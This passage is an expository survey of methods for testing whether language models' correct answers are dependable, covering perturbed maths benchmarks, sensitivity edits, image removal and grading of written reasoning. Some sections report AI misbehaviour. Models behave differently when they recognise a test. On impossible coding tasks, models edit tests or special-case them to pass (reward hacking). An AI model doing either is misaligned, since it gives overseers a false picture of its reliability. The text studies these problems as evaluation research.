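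Most models did worse on the new versions. Google's Gemma2-9B scored 87% on the original 100 questions and averaged 79.1% on the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of real logical reasoning.

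Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasize how much the scores varied. Each of the 50 sets contained one version of every question, and Gemma2-9B's best score was more than 12 percentage points above its worst. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores across 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who truly understands a question would get every version right, so the scores shouldn't vary at all. That is a fair standard for an ideal reasoner, but the model already fails it by getting 21% of the questions wrong, and the spread adds little further evidence.

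It is also less clear than it first appeared that the models did worse on the new versions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, leaving out OpenAI's. Their analysis allowed each template to have its own difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem didn't count as 50 unrelated results. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the change in four of those eight.

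Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked whether arithmetic errors could explain the drop, and found that 98.9% of the calculations Gemma2-9B wrote out were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting them all right by about 2 percentage points. Gemma2-9B's score fell by 8 points, so arithmetic errors alone probably don't explain the drop. A test with 100 original questions can't reliably detect a small drop, so the other models may also have been affected even though their results weren't significant.

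Adding a detail that shouldn't affect the answer produced the most striking results. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With details like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a rerun in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their questions with irrelevant details, so the rerun used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added detail was irrelevant and approved only 117 of the questions. One rejected detail was that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as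 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which plausibly changes the score. On the approved questions, accuracy was at most 2 points lower with the added details than without them, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that many of the errors came from unclear questions. But the filter may have removed difficult questions as well as unclear ones, since a second checker approved 36% of the details, while GPT-5.5 approved only 12%. The kiwi problem still seems clear enough, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

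Changing only the names and numbers now causes few errors on problems this easy. Kutakh drew 1,000 of the GSM-Symbolic versions and compared Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to them with its answers to the original problems. When the model reasoned in words, it was right 97.9% of the time on the originals and 96.6% on the new versions. In 18 cases it got the original right and the new version wrong, and in 5 it did the reverse. All the versions come from 100 templates, so the pairs contain at most 100 different originals, and a few troublesome templates could account for most of the 18 cases.

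### Harder mathematics

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) applied the same idea to competition problems. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1, which is 8. *VAR-MATH* replaced each 1 with a variable *a*, so the correct answer becomes 8*a*². A model that has memorised "8" will be wrong when *a* is 2, because the area is then 32.

They made up to five versions of each problem and calculated two scores. The *loose* score is the average accuracy over all the versions. The *strict* score counts a problem only if the model gets every version right, which is a zero-tolerance standard with a very small neighbourhood. These are some of their results for the 2025 AIME, in percent:

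| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-high | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the fall from the original score to the strict one, but much of that fall would happen even if the new numbers made no difference. A model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would score 80% on the originals but only 33% on the strict measure, which requires five correct answers. A fairer comparison would ask each original problem five times and require all five answers to be correct.

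The loose score shows the effect of the new numbers more directly. For o4-mini-high, it is 6.4 points below the original score, or about two problems on a 30-problem exam. Some of that drop may be due to memorisation, and some to competition setters choosing numbers that work out neatly. Comparing the strict and loose scores shows how the errors were spread across problems. If o4-mini-high had an independent 87% chance on every version, it would get all five right about half the time. It did so on 76.7% of problems, so its errors were concentrated in a minority of problems and its answers to the rest were fairly dependable.

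In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they inserted "not not" before words, reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, and wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the leading models of early 2026, mostly coped well. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered problems. Among models that anyone can download and run, average accuracy fell by as much as 54%.

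Few users write in zigzags, so most of these variants are very different from ordinary questions. A model that can't unscramble the text may still have a sound way of solving the problem, and Claude's refusals aren't wrong answers. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the models' answers to the original problems were lucky.

In another experiment, closer to normal use, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt and marked only the answer to the last. All the openly available models they tested became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. People often ask a model several things in one conversation, so an assessor should include variants in which the question comes after other tasks.

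### Running a program on new inputs

When a model's answer is a computer program, the assessor can run it on new inputs. Suppose a model writes a program that calls a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by four, and the program passes tests for 1996, 2023 and 2024. Running it on every year from 1600 to 2399 takes a fraction of a second and finds all six errors, so the assessor doesn't need to estimate an error rate from a sample. Most programs accept too many inputs to test them all, but an assessor can still try thousands at random and add unusual ones, such as an empty list or a negative number.

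Tests with more inputs have found errors in many programs that earlier tests accepted. In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues expanded the tests in HumanEval, a popular set of short programming tasks, about 80-fold, and models' success rates fell by up to 28.9%. In 2025 Boxi Yu and colleagues wrote extra tests for SWE-bench, in which models produce *patches*, or changes to the code, to fix reported problems in real software. They found 345 patches that the original tests had wrongly accepted.

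Those patches were wrong, but they produced correct outputs on the original tests, which were too weak to expose the errors. Stronger tests can also give wrong results, such as rejecting a good patch because it doesn't use an error message that the task never mentioned.

Rerunning a program tests only that program, so to find out whether the model writes dependable programs, the assessor has to vary the task and have the model write a new program each time. Kutakh did this by having Claude Haiku 4.5 answer the GSM-Symbolic problems with code. When the model wrote a single program for each problem, its accuracy fell from 97.2% on the originals to 95.5% on the new versions, and 3.1% of the problems went from right to wrong. When it reasoned in words, 1.8% did, though the differences between Kutakh's methods weren't statistically significant. Code prevents most arithmetic slips, but it doesn't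 correct a calculation that the model has set up wrongly.

### Variants that mislead

If a variant is harder than the original, a model may get it wrong even if its original answer wasn't lucky. For example, a model that multiplies two-digit numbers properly might make mistakes with nine-digit ones. Długosz and colleagues measured one source of difficulty by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. Changing 12 and 40 to 120 and 400 raises this total by 2. An assessor can use a measure like this to match variants to the original, or to check whether errors become more common as the numbers grow. The assessor should still include harder questions that users are likely to ask, but report errors on them separately.

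Variants can also be too familiar. Kutakh says the GSM-Symbolic problems have never been on the internet. That was true when Mirzadeh and colleagues generated them, but they published the templates and data in 2024, so later models may have trained on them. Generating new numbers from a published template helps only partly, because a model may have learned to solve that template for any numbers. Its answers would then be safe within the template, but a high score would be weak evidence of ability on other problems. The assessor needs new problems that have never been public to measure more general ability. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, researchers who ran earlier retests of this kind attributed part of the drop in models' scores to memorisation.

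A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Monitoring it in real use could help to reveal this, but that may be getting harder. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Anthropic has looked for signs that recognising a test affects what its models do, by examining Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the model would have behaved if it had not treated the situation as a test.

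Those tests concerned conduct, and there is little obvious reason why a model would simplify fractions differently in an exam. The risk is greater for tasks where care is optional, such as checking a source before quoting it. If a model checks its sources only when it detects signs of a test, even thousands of correct answers to the variants would leave its error rate in real use unknown. Variants that look like test questions, with eight worked examples in front of them, make this problem more likely. An assessor can reduce it by building variants from questions people have asked in real use, with the same format and tools, and by checking some of the model's answers to real users to see whether the error rates match.

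## Changing the facts to test for sensitivity

Suppose a shop's chatbot can read the shop's returns policy, which allows 30 days. A customer asks whether she can return a coat she bought 20 days ago, and the chatbot correctly says yes. To test whether that answer was sensitive to the policy, an assessor changes "30 days" to "14 days" and asks again, so the correct answer is now no. If the chatbot still says yes, its first answer was probably based on what shops usually allow, and was right only because this shop's policy was a common one.

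A sensitivity test makes the smallest edit that changes the correct answer, then checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The edit should be small because the model might change its answer for some other reason if the policy were heavily rewritten. Unlike a safety test, which counts errors on any similar question, a sensitivity test uses only cases where the original answer would be wrong and checks whether the model still gives it.

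The method has to stay the same while the facts change, so the assessor shouldn't announce the edit. A chatbot told "the policy has changed, so read it carefully" may consult the policy for the first time.

After the edit, the model may give the new correct answer, repeat the old one, or give a different wrong answer. Only the second result shows that the original answer wasn't sensitive to the edited fact. A different wrong answer means the model responded to the change but got the new question wrong, so the assessor should count it separately.

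One edit is rarely enough, so the assessor should change the correct answer in several different ways. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that none of the fake barns in Henry's district could have been red. Henry sees a real red barn and believes that there is a red barn in front of him. If there hadn't been one, he would have seen something that wasn't red, so his belief is sensitive even though he can't tell a barn from a fake. Topey treats beliefs like this as sensitive but not properly responsive to the facts. Similarly, a model that recommends drug doses might lower the dose whenever it sees the word "dialysis". It would pass if the assessor's only edit was to add that the patient is on dialysis, but fail if the edit described severe kidney disease in other words.

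### When the answer could not have been false

No change to the facts can make 42 × 17 equal anything but 714, so an assessor can instead change a premise of the question to make a different answer correct. If the assessor changes 42 to 43, the answer becomes 731, and a model that recites 714 for anything resembling the original question will get it wrong. This tests whether the model's answer depends on the numbers in the question. Some philosophers of mathematics also worry about whether the answer would have been different if arithmetic itself had been different, but nobody can test that.

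### Tracking as a pair of probabilities

In 2005 the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush replaced Nozick's claims about possible worlds with probabilities. Let *A* be a claim that is true in some cases and false in others, such as "this growth is benign". A model tracks *A* if

- P(model says *A* | *A* is true) is high, and
- P(model says *A* | *A* is false) is low.

The first condition corresponds to adherence and the second to sensitivity. An assessor can estimate both by counting and set thresholds, such as at least 95% for the first and at most 5% for the second.

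Suppose a classifier says "benign" for every image it receives. On 1,000 images, of which 10 show malignant growths, it is right 99% of the time. A second classifier examines the images and makes more mistakes:

| | Always says "benign" | Examines the image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 949 of 1,000 (94.9%) |
| Says "benign" when the growth is benign | 990 of 990 (100%) | 940 of 990 (94.9%) |
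| Says "benign" when the growth is malignant | 10 of 10 (100%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

The first classifier's report does not depend on the case it is given. Its two rates are therefore equal, and a patient's chance of having a malignant growth stays at 1% after the report. When the second classifier labels a growth benign, that chance falls from 1% to 1 in 941. The first classifier has the better overall score only because malignant growths are rare.

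Both rates are calculated separately for benign and malignant growths, so they don't depend on how common each kind is. An assessor can therefore test 200 typical images of each. That is much better than relying on the original 10 malignant images, because a classifier that catches nine of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Statisticians use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the share of malignant growths that a test labels malignant. *Specificity* is the share of benign growths that it labels benign. The classifier that labels every growth benign has a statistical sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%.

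Philosophers treat sensitivity as a property of a particular answer. A "benign" answer is sensitive if the classifier would not have labeled a malignant growth benign, so high statistical sensitivity is good evidence for it. But a "malignant" answer is sensitive if the classifier would not have labeled a benign growth malignant, and the evidence for that is high *specificity*. The earlier medical test that misses a third of real cases has a statistical sensitivity of only 67%, yet all its positive results are sensitive in the philosophers' sense.

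### Small edits that need a new method

In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues popularised testing language models with minimal edits, under the name *contrast sets*. Experts made small changes to examples from ten language datasets, usually so that the correct answer changed, and models' performance fell by up to 25%. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses a newer version, in which a language model minimally rewrites a multiple-choice question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct. The options stay the same, so a model that merely recognises the list will choose the old answer.

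*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to 279 difficult problems from mathematics competitions. Twelve doctoral students produced two edited versions of each problem, both worded much like the original but with a different answer. The original method still works on the "simple" version but not on the "hard" one.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random are in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people give presentations in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. There are 720 possible orders, of which 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the hard version wrong in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of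 those ten, it treated the new condition as if it were the old one.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE of Thinking*, tested newer open models on 115 of the problems. These are some of the scores on those 115, in percent, with the first three rows from Huang and colleagues and the last two from Song and colleagues:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 63.5 | 41.7 |
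| o1-mini | 94.8 | 97.4 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.2 | 95.7 | 79.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 92.0 | 95.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 |

The simple edits also changed the correct answer, and these models scored about as well on them as on the originals, so the models were not just reciting answers. The lower scores on the hard edits are more difficult to interpret because those edits usually made the problems harder too. A model could detect the change and still lack the skill to solve the new problem.

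A more direct measure is how often a wrong answer to the edited problem is the correct answer to the original. Such answers made up less than 10% of errors on the hard edits for all but three of the 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested. The three exceptions were among the strongest models, which made fewer mistakes of other kinds. Huang and colleagues also read a sample of 20 errors and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's came from reusing something from the original problem. For example, one problem originally asked for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and the edited version asked for only the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini still listed them all.

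To test whether models changed their approach, Song and colleagues had another model label each step of the solutions as one of 11 kinds of action, such as splitting a problem into cases or working backwards. In all six models, the mix of actions changed more after hard edits than after simple ones, even in the first few steps. So a low score on the hard edits doesn't prove that a model stuck to its old method. But the labels are broad, and a model could change its mix of actions while still relying on an assumption that no longer holds.

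Users may unknowingly make this problem worse by giving a model a similar solved example. Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the hard version. This corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also led them to get many other problems wrong, and most models improved by less than 5% overall. A search for text similar to the edited problem nearly always returned the original first, so a tool that looks up solved examples would often give the model a misleading one.

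### Changing the options

In multiple-choice questions, an assessor can change which option is correct without changing anything else. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84%, o3-mini's from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%.

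Bedi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning about the patient. Another explanation is that medical exams often ask for the "most appropriate" treatment, so a model may choose the best remaining option. The clinician rejected almost a third of the edits, which suggests that it is often unclear whether an option is wrong or only second-best.

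*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a related test that removed every correct option and added "none of the above". When the remaining options were random ones from elsewhere in the dataset, models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. With the original wrong options, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on general-knowledge questions, but only 7% to 37% of the time on human rights cases. So the models could choose "none of the above", but often didn't when the wrong answers were plausible. When the human rights cases didn't include that option, the models' average confidence in a wrong answer was at least 74%.

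Removing the answer options from a question shows how much a model depends on them. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models medical questions with and without the options, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the options were removed. Some of this drop is unsurprising, since recognising an answer is easier than recalling it and some exam questions make little sense without their options. But a doctor using a model wouldn't have a list of options to give it, so the lower figure may be closer to the accuracy they would see.

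Nananukul and Kejriwal also hid the questions and showed the models only the options. The strongest models reconstructed about one question in four. This suggests they had seen those questions before, although distinctive options can also make a question easy to guess. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memory of particular questions probably doesn't explain most of their success.

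### Removing the evidence

If a question is about an X-ray, an assessor can delete the X-ray and ask again. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on four leading models, using six sets of questions about images and videos. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They often described details of the missing image as if they could see it.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model that couldn't process images on the text of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its correct answers can't have been sensitive to what the X-rays showed, because it never received them. It had learned to use clues in the wording of the questions and options.

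The 70% to 80% figure needs some care because it doesn't account for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that scores 50% with the images and guesses at random without them still keeps half its accuracy. Some of the text is also legitimate evidence. A doctor would also consider it relevant that a patient is a lifelong smoker who has been losing weight.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 46% of image questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Five models that each had an independent 12% chance of being right would do about as well, so the figure is less serious than it may seem. The results for separate subjects are more informative. The image raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point in one subject but by 77 points in another. The paper also defines a measure that is zero exactly when the image makes no difference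 to the probabilities of the model's answers. A zero is much like the equal rates of the classifier that always outputs "benign".

GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without comment. The instruction apparently made it use a different method. To learn how a model normally reaches its answers, an assessor should therefore remove the image without saying so.

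A model that is given no image should say so. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs it hasn't received. But a model that always reports a missing image might still make little use of the images it does get. A better test of sensitivity is to swap the X-ray for one from a patient with a different condition, leave the text unchanged, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

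### Tasks that no correct program can pass

Developers often treat passing the tests as a sign that a model's program meets its specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) checks whether that sign is dependable by changing the tests to contradict the specification. One task asks for a program that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have equally many odd and even digits. Between 10 and 20, two multiples of 3 qualify, 12 and 18. The altered test expects three, so a correct program fails it. If a model's program passes, its success doesn't depend on meeting the specification.

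The models had instructions to follow the specification and to stop if the tests conflicted with it. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed 76% of the tasks that involved fixing real software when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the expected result, or that made every comparison evaluate as equal.

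Newer models also do this, at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of altered versions of the shorter problems, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, or 20% when the prompt discouraged such tricks. The corresponding rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%.

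The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under a strict one. On tasks involving real software, Zhong and colleagues also let models flag a problem for a human and stop, which reduced GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory tests from 54% to 9%. An assessor should therefore use the prompt that developers will use, and give the model a way to report that a task can't be done.

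A model that passes impossible tasks may still write correct programs when the tests are sound. But passing is weak evidence that a program is correct, because the model might have passed with an incorrect one. The developer can get better evidence by checking the program against tests the model can't see.

An edit meant to make a task impossible can leave it solvable. For the real software tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran both the known correct solution and the unchanged original code against the altered tests. If either passed, they removed the task, which eliminated 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong result. They had no standard solutions for the shorter problems, so they couldn't check those this way.

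### Edits that mislead

Edits can leave patterns that raise a model's score without making its answers more sensitive to the facts. In the 68 medical questions that Bedi and colleagues edited, "None of the other answers" was always correct, so a model that chose it every time would have scored 100%. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase in other questions would stop this strategy from working. Asadi and colleagues warn that questions written by language models can contain hidden patterns too. If a model writes the edits, it should also rewrite some questions without changing their answers.

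A model may also have a good reason to ignore an edit. Suppose an assessor changes Australia's capital from "Canberra" to "Melbourne" in an encyclopedia article, gives the article to a model, and asks what the capital is. A model that answers "Canberra" is right, because editing the article doesn't change the capital. To test whether the model uses the documents it receives, the assessor should ask what the article says, or edit something the model couldn't already know, such as a shop's returns policy. Noticing a false statement is a separate skill and needs its own test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 covers false premises and missing context under separate headings.

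### When safety and sensitivity disagree

Suppose an office assistant has no access to the backup system's records. Someone asks whether last night's backup finished, and it correctly answers yes, because the backups have run without a fault for years. If the system is so well maintained that a failure was only a remote possibility, the answer was safe. But it wasn't sensitive, because the assistant would have given the same answer if the backup had failed. The assistant is in the same position as Ernie, who assumes that his rubbish has reached the basement.

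The assistant's reasoning may be sound, since it gave a sensible default answer and no method could have done better with the same information. If a missed failure would be expensive, the company should connect the assistant to the records or set up an alarm. Once the assistant can read the records, an assessor can edit them to show a failure and ask again. If it still says yes, its method is at fault. Always saying "benign" is a much worse default in screening, where the purpose is to find the rare exceptions.

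The model that miscounted the reflections has the opposite problem. Its original answer, (−7, −1), is correct for any even number of moves. For an odd number, the correct answer is (7, 3), and the model's faulty method gives (7, −1), (7, 3) or (−7, 1), depending on the number, but never (−7, −1). The original answer is therefore sensitive to whether the number of moves is odd or even, but it isn't safe, because the same method gives wrong answers for five moves and for seven.

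An assessor who checked only whether the model repeated its old answer would miss the error. The assessor has to compare each new answer with the new correct one. Even then, a single edit could mislead, because the faulty method happens to give the right answer for three moves and for nine. The method is unreliable for other problems of the same kind, even though its answers change with the facts. The fix is to correct the model's working. More information wouldn't help, because the question already contained everything the model needed.

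## Checking the written reasoning

Someone who reads the model's solution to the rhombus problem can find both of its mistakes, which changing the numbers would never expose. Process grading can therefore catch errors that varying the question misses, and it needs only one attempt at the original question. But it checks only what the model wrote down, and the model may have reached its answer some other way.

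### Five ways to grade the steps

Researchers usually judge other graders by how well they agree with expert readers, who are slow and expensive. Mang and colleagues paid doctoral students $27.50 an hour to read solutions. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set for automatic graders, three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The developers discarded about 15% of the solutions, partly because the three readers couldn't agree. Experts also disagree about marks. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had two experts mark the same 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, giving each solution a mark out of 7. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark of each other on 85%.

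A general language model can do the job for much less. The assessor gives it the problem, the solution to be checked and sometimes a reference solution, and asks for a verdict. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports costs of about 16 cents per proof with Claude Opus 4.7 and less than a fifth of a cent with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model.

Developers can also train a model, called a *process reward model*, to score steps. It learns from solutions with labelled steps, and those labels are the main expense. Mang and colleagues estimate that scoring every step with Gemini 2.5 Pro would take about 200 calls for a problem with ten 20-step solutions.

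They wrote each *rubric*, or marking scheme for one problem, with a single model call. A smaller model can then mark any number of solutions against it. A rubric for the reflection problem might award marks for carrying out all three parts of every move. It shouldn't require a particular method, because a valid but unusual solution would then lose marks.

The strictest grader is a *proof checker*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Running one takes very little computation, but someone first has to write the problem and the whole proof in a formal language.

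### What counts as an error

Graders also need a rule for which faults matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had readers look for the first false statement in each solution, even if the model later corrected it or it had no effect on the result. An incomplete justification didn't count as a fault. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, let readers ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, but had them reject solutions that left out essential steps.

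Rules also differ on whether to presume that a solution is correct. *PRIME* (2026) instructs its judge to do so, while *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tells its readers to accept a claim only if the proof sufficiently justifies it.

The second solution to the reflection problem has only one mistake, a slip in its final check. It is unsound if every false statement counts as an error, but sound under Wang and colleagues' rule. Two studies could therefore report very different rates of unsound reasoning for the same solutions.

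### Six types of unsound correct solution

Mang and colleagues collected four responses to each of 170 mathematics problems from a small model that they had trained with outcome grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways in which bad reasoning had led to correct answers. Four annotators then read the responses, discarded five problems, and sorted the unsound correct solutions into six types:

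| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't 0. The solution is *x* = 2, so the division was allowed. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Sees that *n*² + *n* is even for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is. | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes *x* = 1003, which is correct, after confused working that doesn't lead there. | 21 |
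| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The triangle with the largest area is indeed equilateral. | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets *x* = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of *x*. | 15 |

These counts add up to 131, but elsewhere Mang and colleagues report that annotators found 152 unsound solutions among the same model's correct answers. They don't explain the difference. Annotators could label a solution "Other", which might account for the missing 21, although the final stage of the work was meant to incorporate those cases into the list. Counting solutions with several faults more than once would make the total too high, so it can't explain the gap. The counts are best read as a rough guide to which types are common.

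The 152 unsound solutions were 38% of the model's 403 correct answers. The rate varied widely between problem sets. When Mang and colleagues combined this model with one trained by process grading, annotators rejected 14% of the correct answers on MATH500, a fairly easy set, and 53% on the much harder OlympiadBench.

Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern, and on AIME problems their human readers found higher rates for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics. Llama-3.1-70B did worse than the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, despite being about 50 times as large, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

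### Rates for stronger models

To test leading models of 2025, Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model answered each problem once, and human annotators read the solutions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26, and 12 of o4-mini's 25.

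These are not general rates, because the selection favours problems where bad reasoning can reach the right answer. One asks how many pairs of positive numbers (*a*, *b*) satisfy

(1 + 2*a*)(2 + 2*b*)(2*a* + *b*) = 32*ab*.

Claude Sonnet 4 found one pair by trial, tried a few others without success, and claimed that there were no more. The claim is true, but trying a few pairs doesn't prove it. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the three brackets are at least 2√(2*a*), 4√*b* and 2√(2*ab*). These bounds multiply to 32*ab*, so the equation holds only when each bracket equals its lower bound, which happens only at *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1. If the equation had 33 in place of 32, infinitely many pairs would satisfy it, and a solver who stopped after finding one would be wrong.

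The samples are also small, so GPT-5's 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 30% on such problems. And o4-mini often gave very brief solutions, so some of its 12 may have been sound arguments that it didn't write out in full.

Comparable figures for newer models are scarce. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) had people mark the reasoning behind 996 correct answers, and 6.6% received very low marks. But the marks depended mainly on how many steps of a standard solution the model had covered, so a sound but unusual solution could score badly, and a standard one could score well despite a false step.

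*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles instead of mathematics. On trick riddles, Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly 98.8% of the time, but its reasoning properly justified its answer only 89.3% of the time, so at least 9% of its answers were correct without a good justification. On questions with no trick, its accuracy fell to 30%, and in more than three quarters of them it still reasoned as if there were a trick. So even a well-argued answer to a trick riddle could have come from a habit of expecting tricks, and someone reading only that answer wouldn't notice.

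The most demanding mathematics tests often don't examine reasoning. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of them correctly in September 2026, but the graders compared only final answers. The contributors were supposed to choose answers that nobody could guess, yet several questions turned out to have very few possible answers. Guessing can explain only a small part of such a high score, but the score doesn't show how many of the 91 correct answers came from sound reasoning.

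### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Reading thousands of solutions by hand is rarely practical, so Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge for most of their results. They first compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 859 correct answers:

| Annotators' verdict | Judge called it unsound | Judge called it sound |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound (304) | 295 | 9 |
| Sound (555) | 93 | 462 |

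The judge caught 97% of the unsound solutions, but it also flagged 17% of the sound ones. If it flags 30% of a new batch, the true share of unsound solutions is therefore much lower. Let *p* be that share. The flags consist of 295/304 of the unsound solutions and 93/555 of the sound ones, so

0.30 = (295/304)*p* + (93/555)(1 − *p*),

which gives

*p* = (0.30 − 0.168)/(0.970 − 0.168) ≈ 16.5%.

In a batch of 1,000 correct answers, about 165 would be unsound, and the judge would flag 160 of them. It would also flag about 140 of the 835 sound ones.

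This correction assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the new batch. A flagged share of 30% corrects to 20% with the error rates from problems in the AMC, a school competition, but to 14% with those from AIME problems. If the judge flagged only 10% of a batch, the formula would give a negative share, a clear sign that the old error rates no longer applied. An assessor should therefore have people check a random sample from each new batch.

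A good estimate of the overall share doesn't identify which flags are wrong. On MATH500, where few solutions were unsound, only 44 of the 94 solutions the judge flagged were actually unsound. On OlympiadBench, 118 of 136 were. The judge wrongly flagged about the same fraction of sound solutions in both sets, but MATH500 had many more sound solutions. On easy problems like those in MATH500, an assessor who threw out every flagged solution would lose more sound solutions than unsound ones.

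### How well automatic graders do

Researchers often summarise a detector with its *F1 score*. If *P* is the share of flagged solutions that really are unsound, and *R* is the share of unsound solutions that the detector flags, then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Mang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Pro at recognising sound solutions. For catching unsound ones, their counts give a precision of 76%, a recall of 97% and an F1 score of 0.85.

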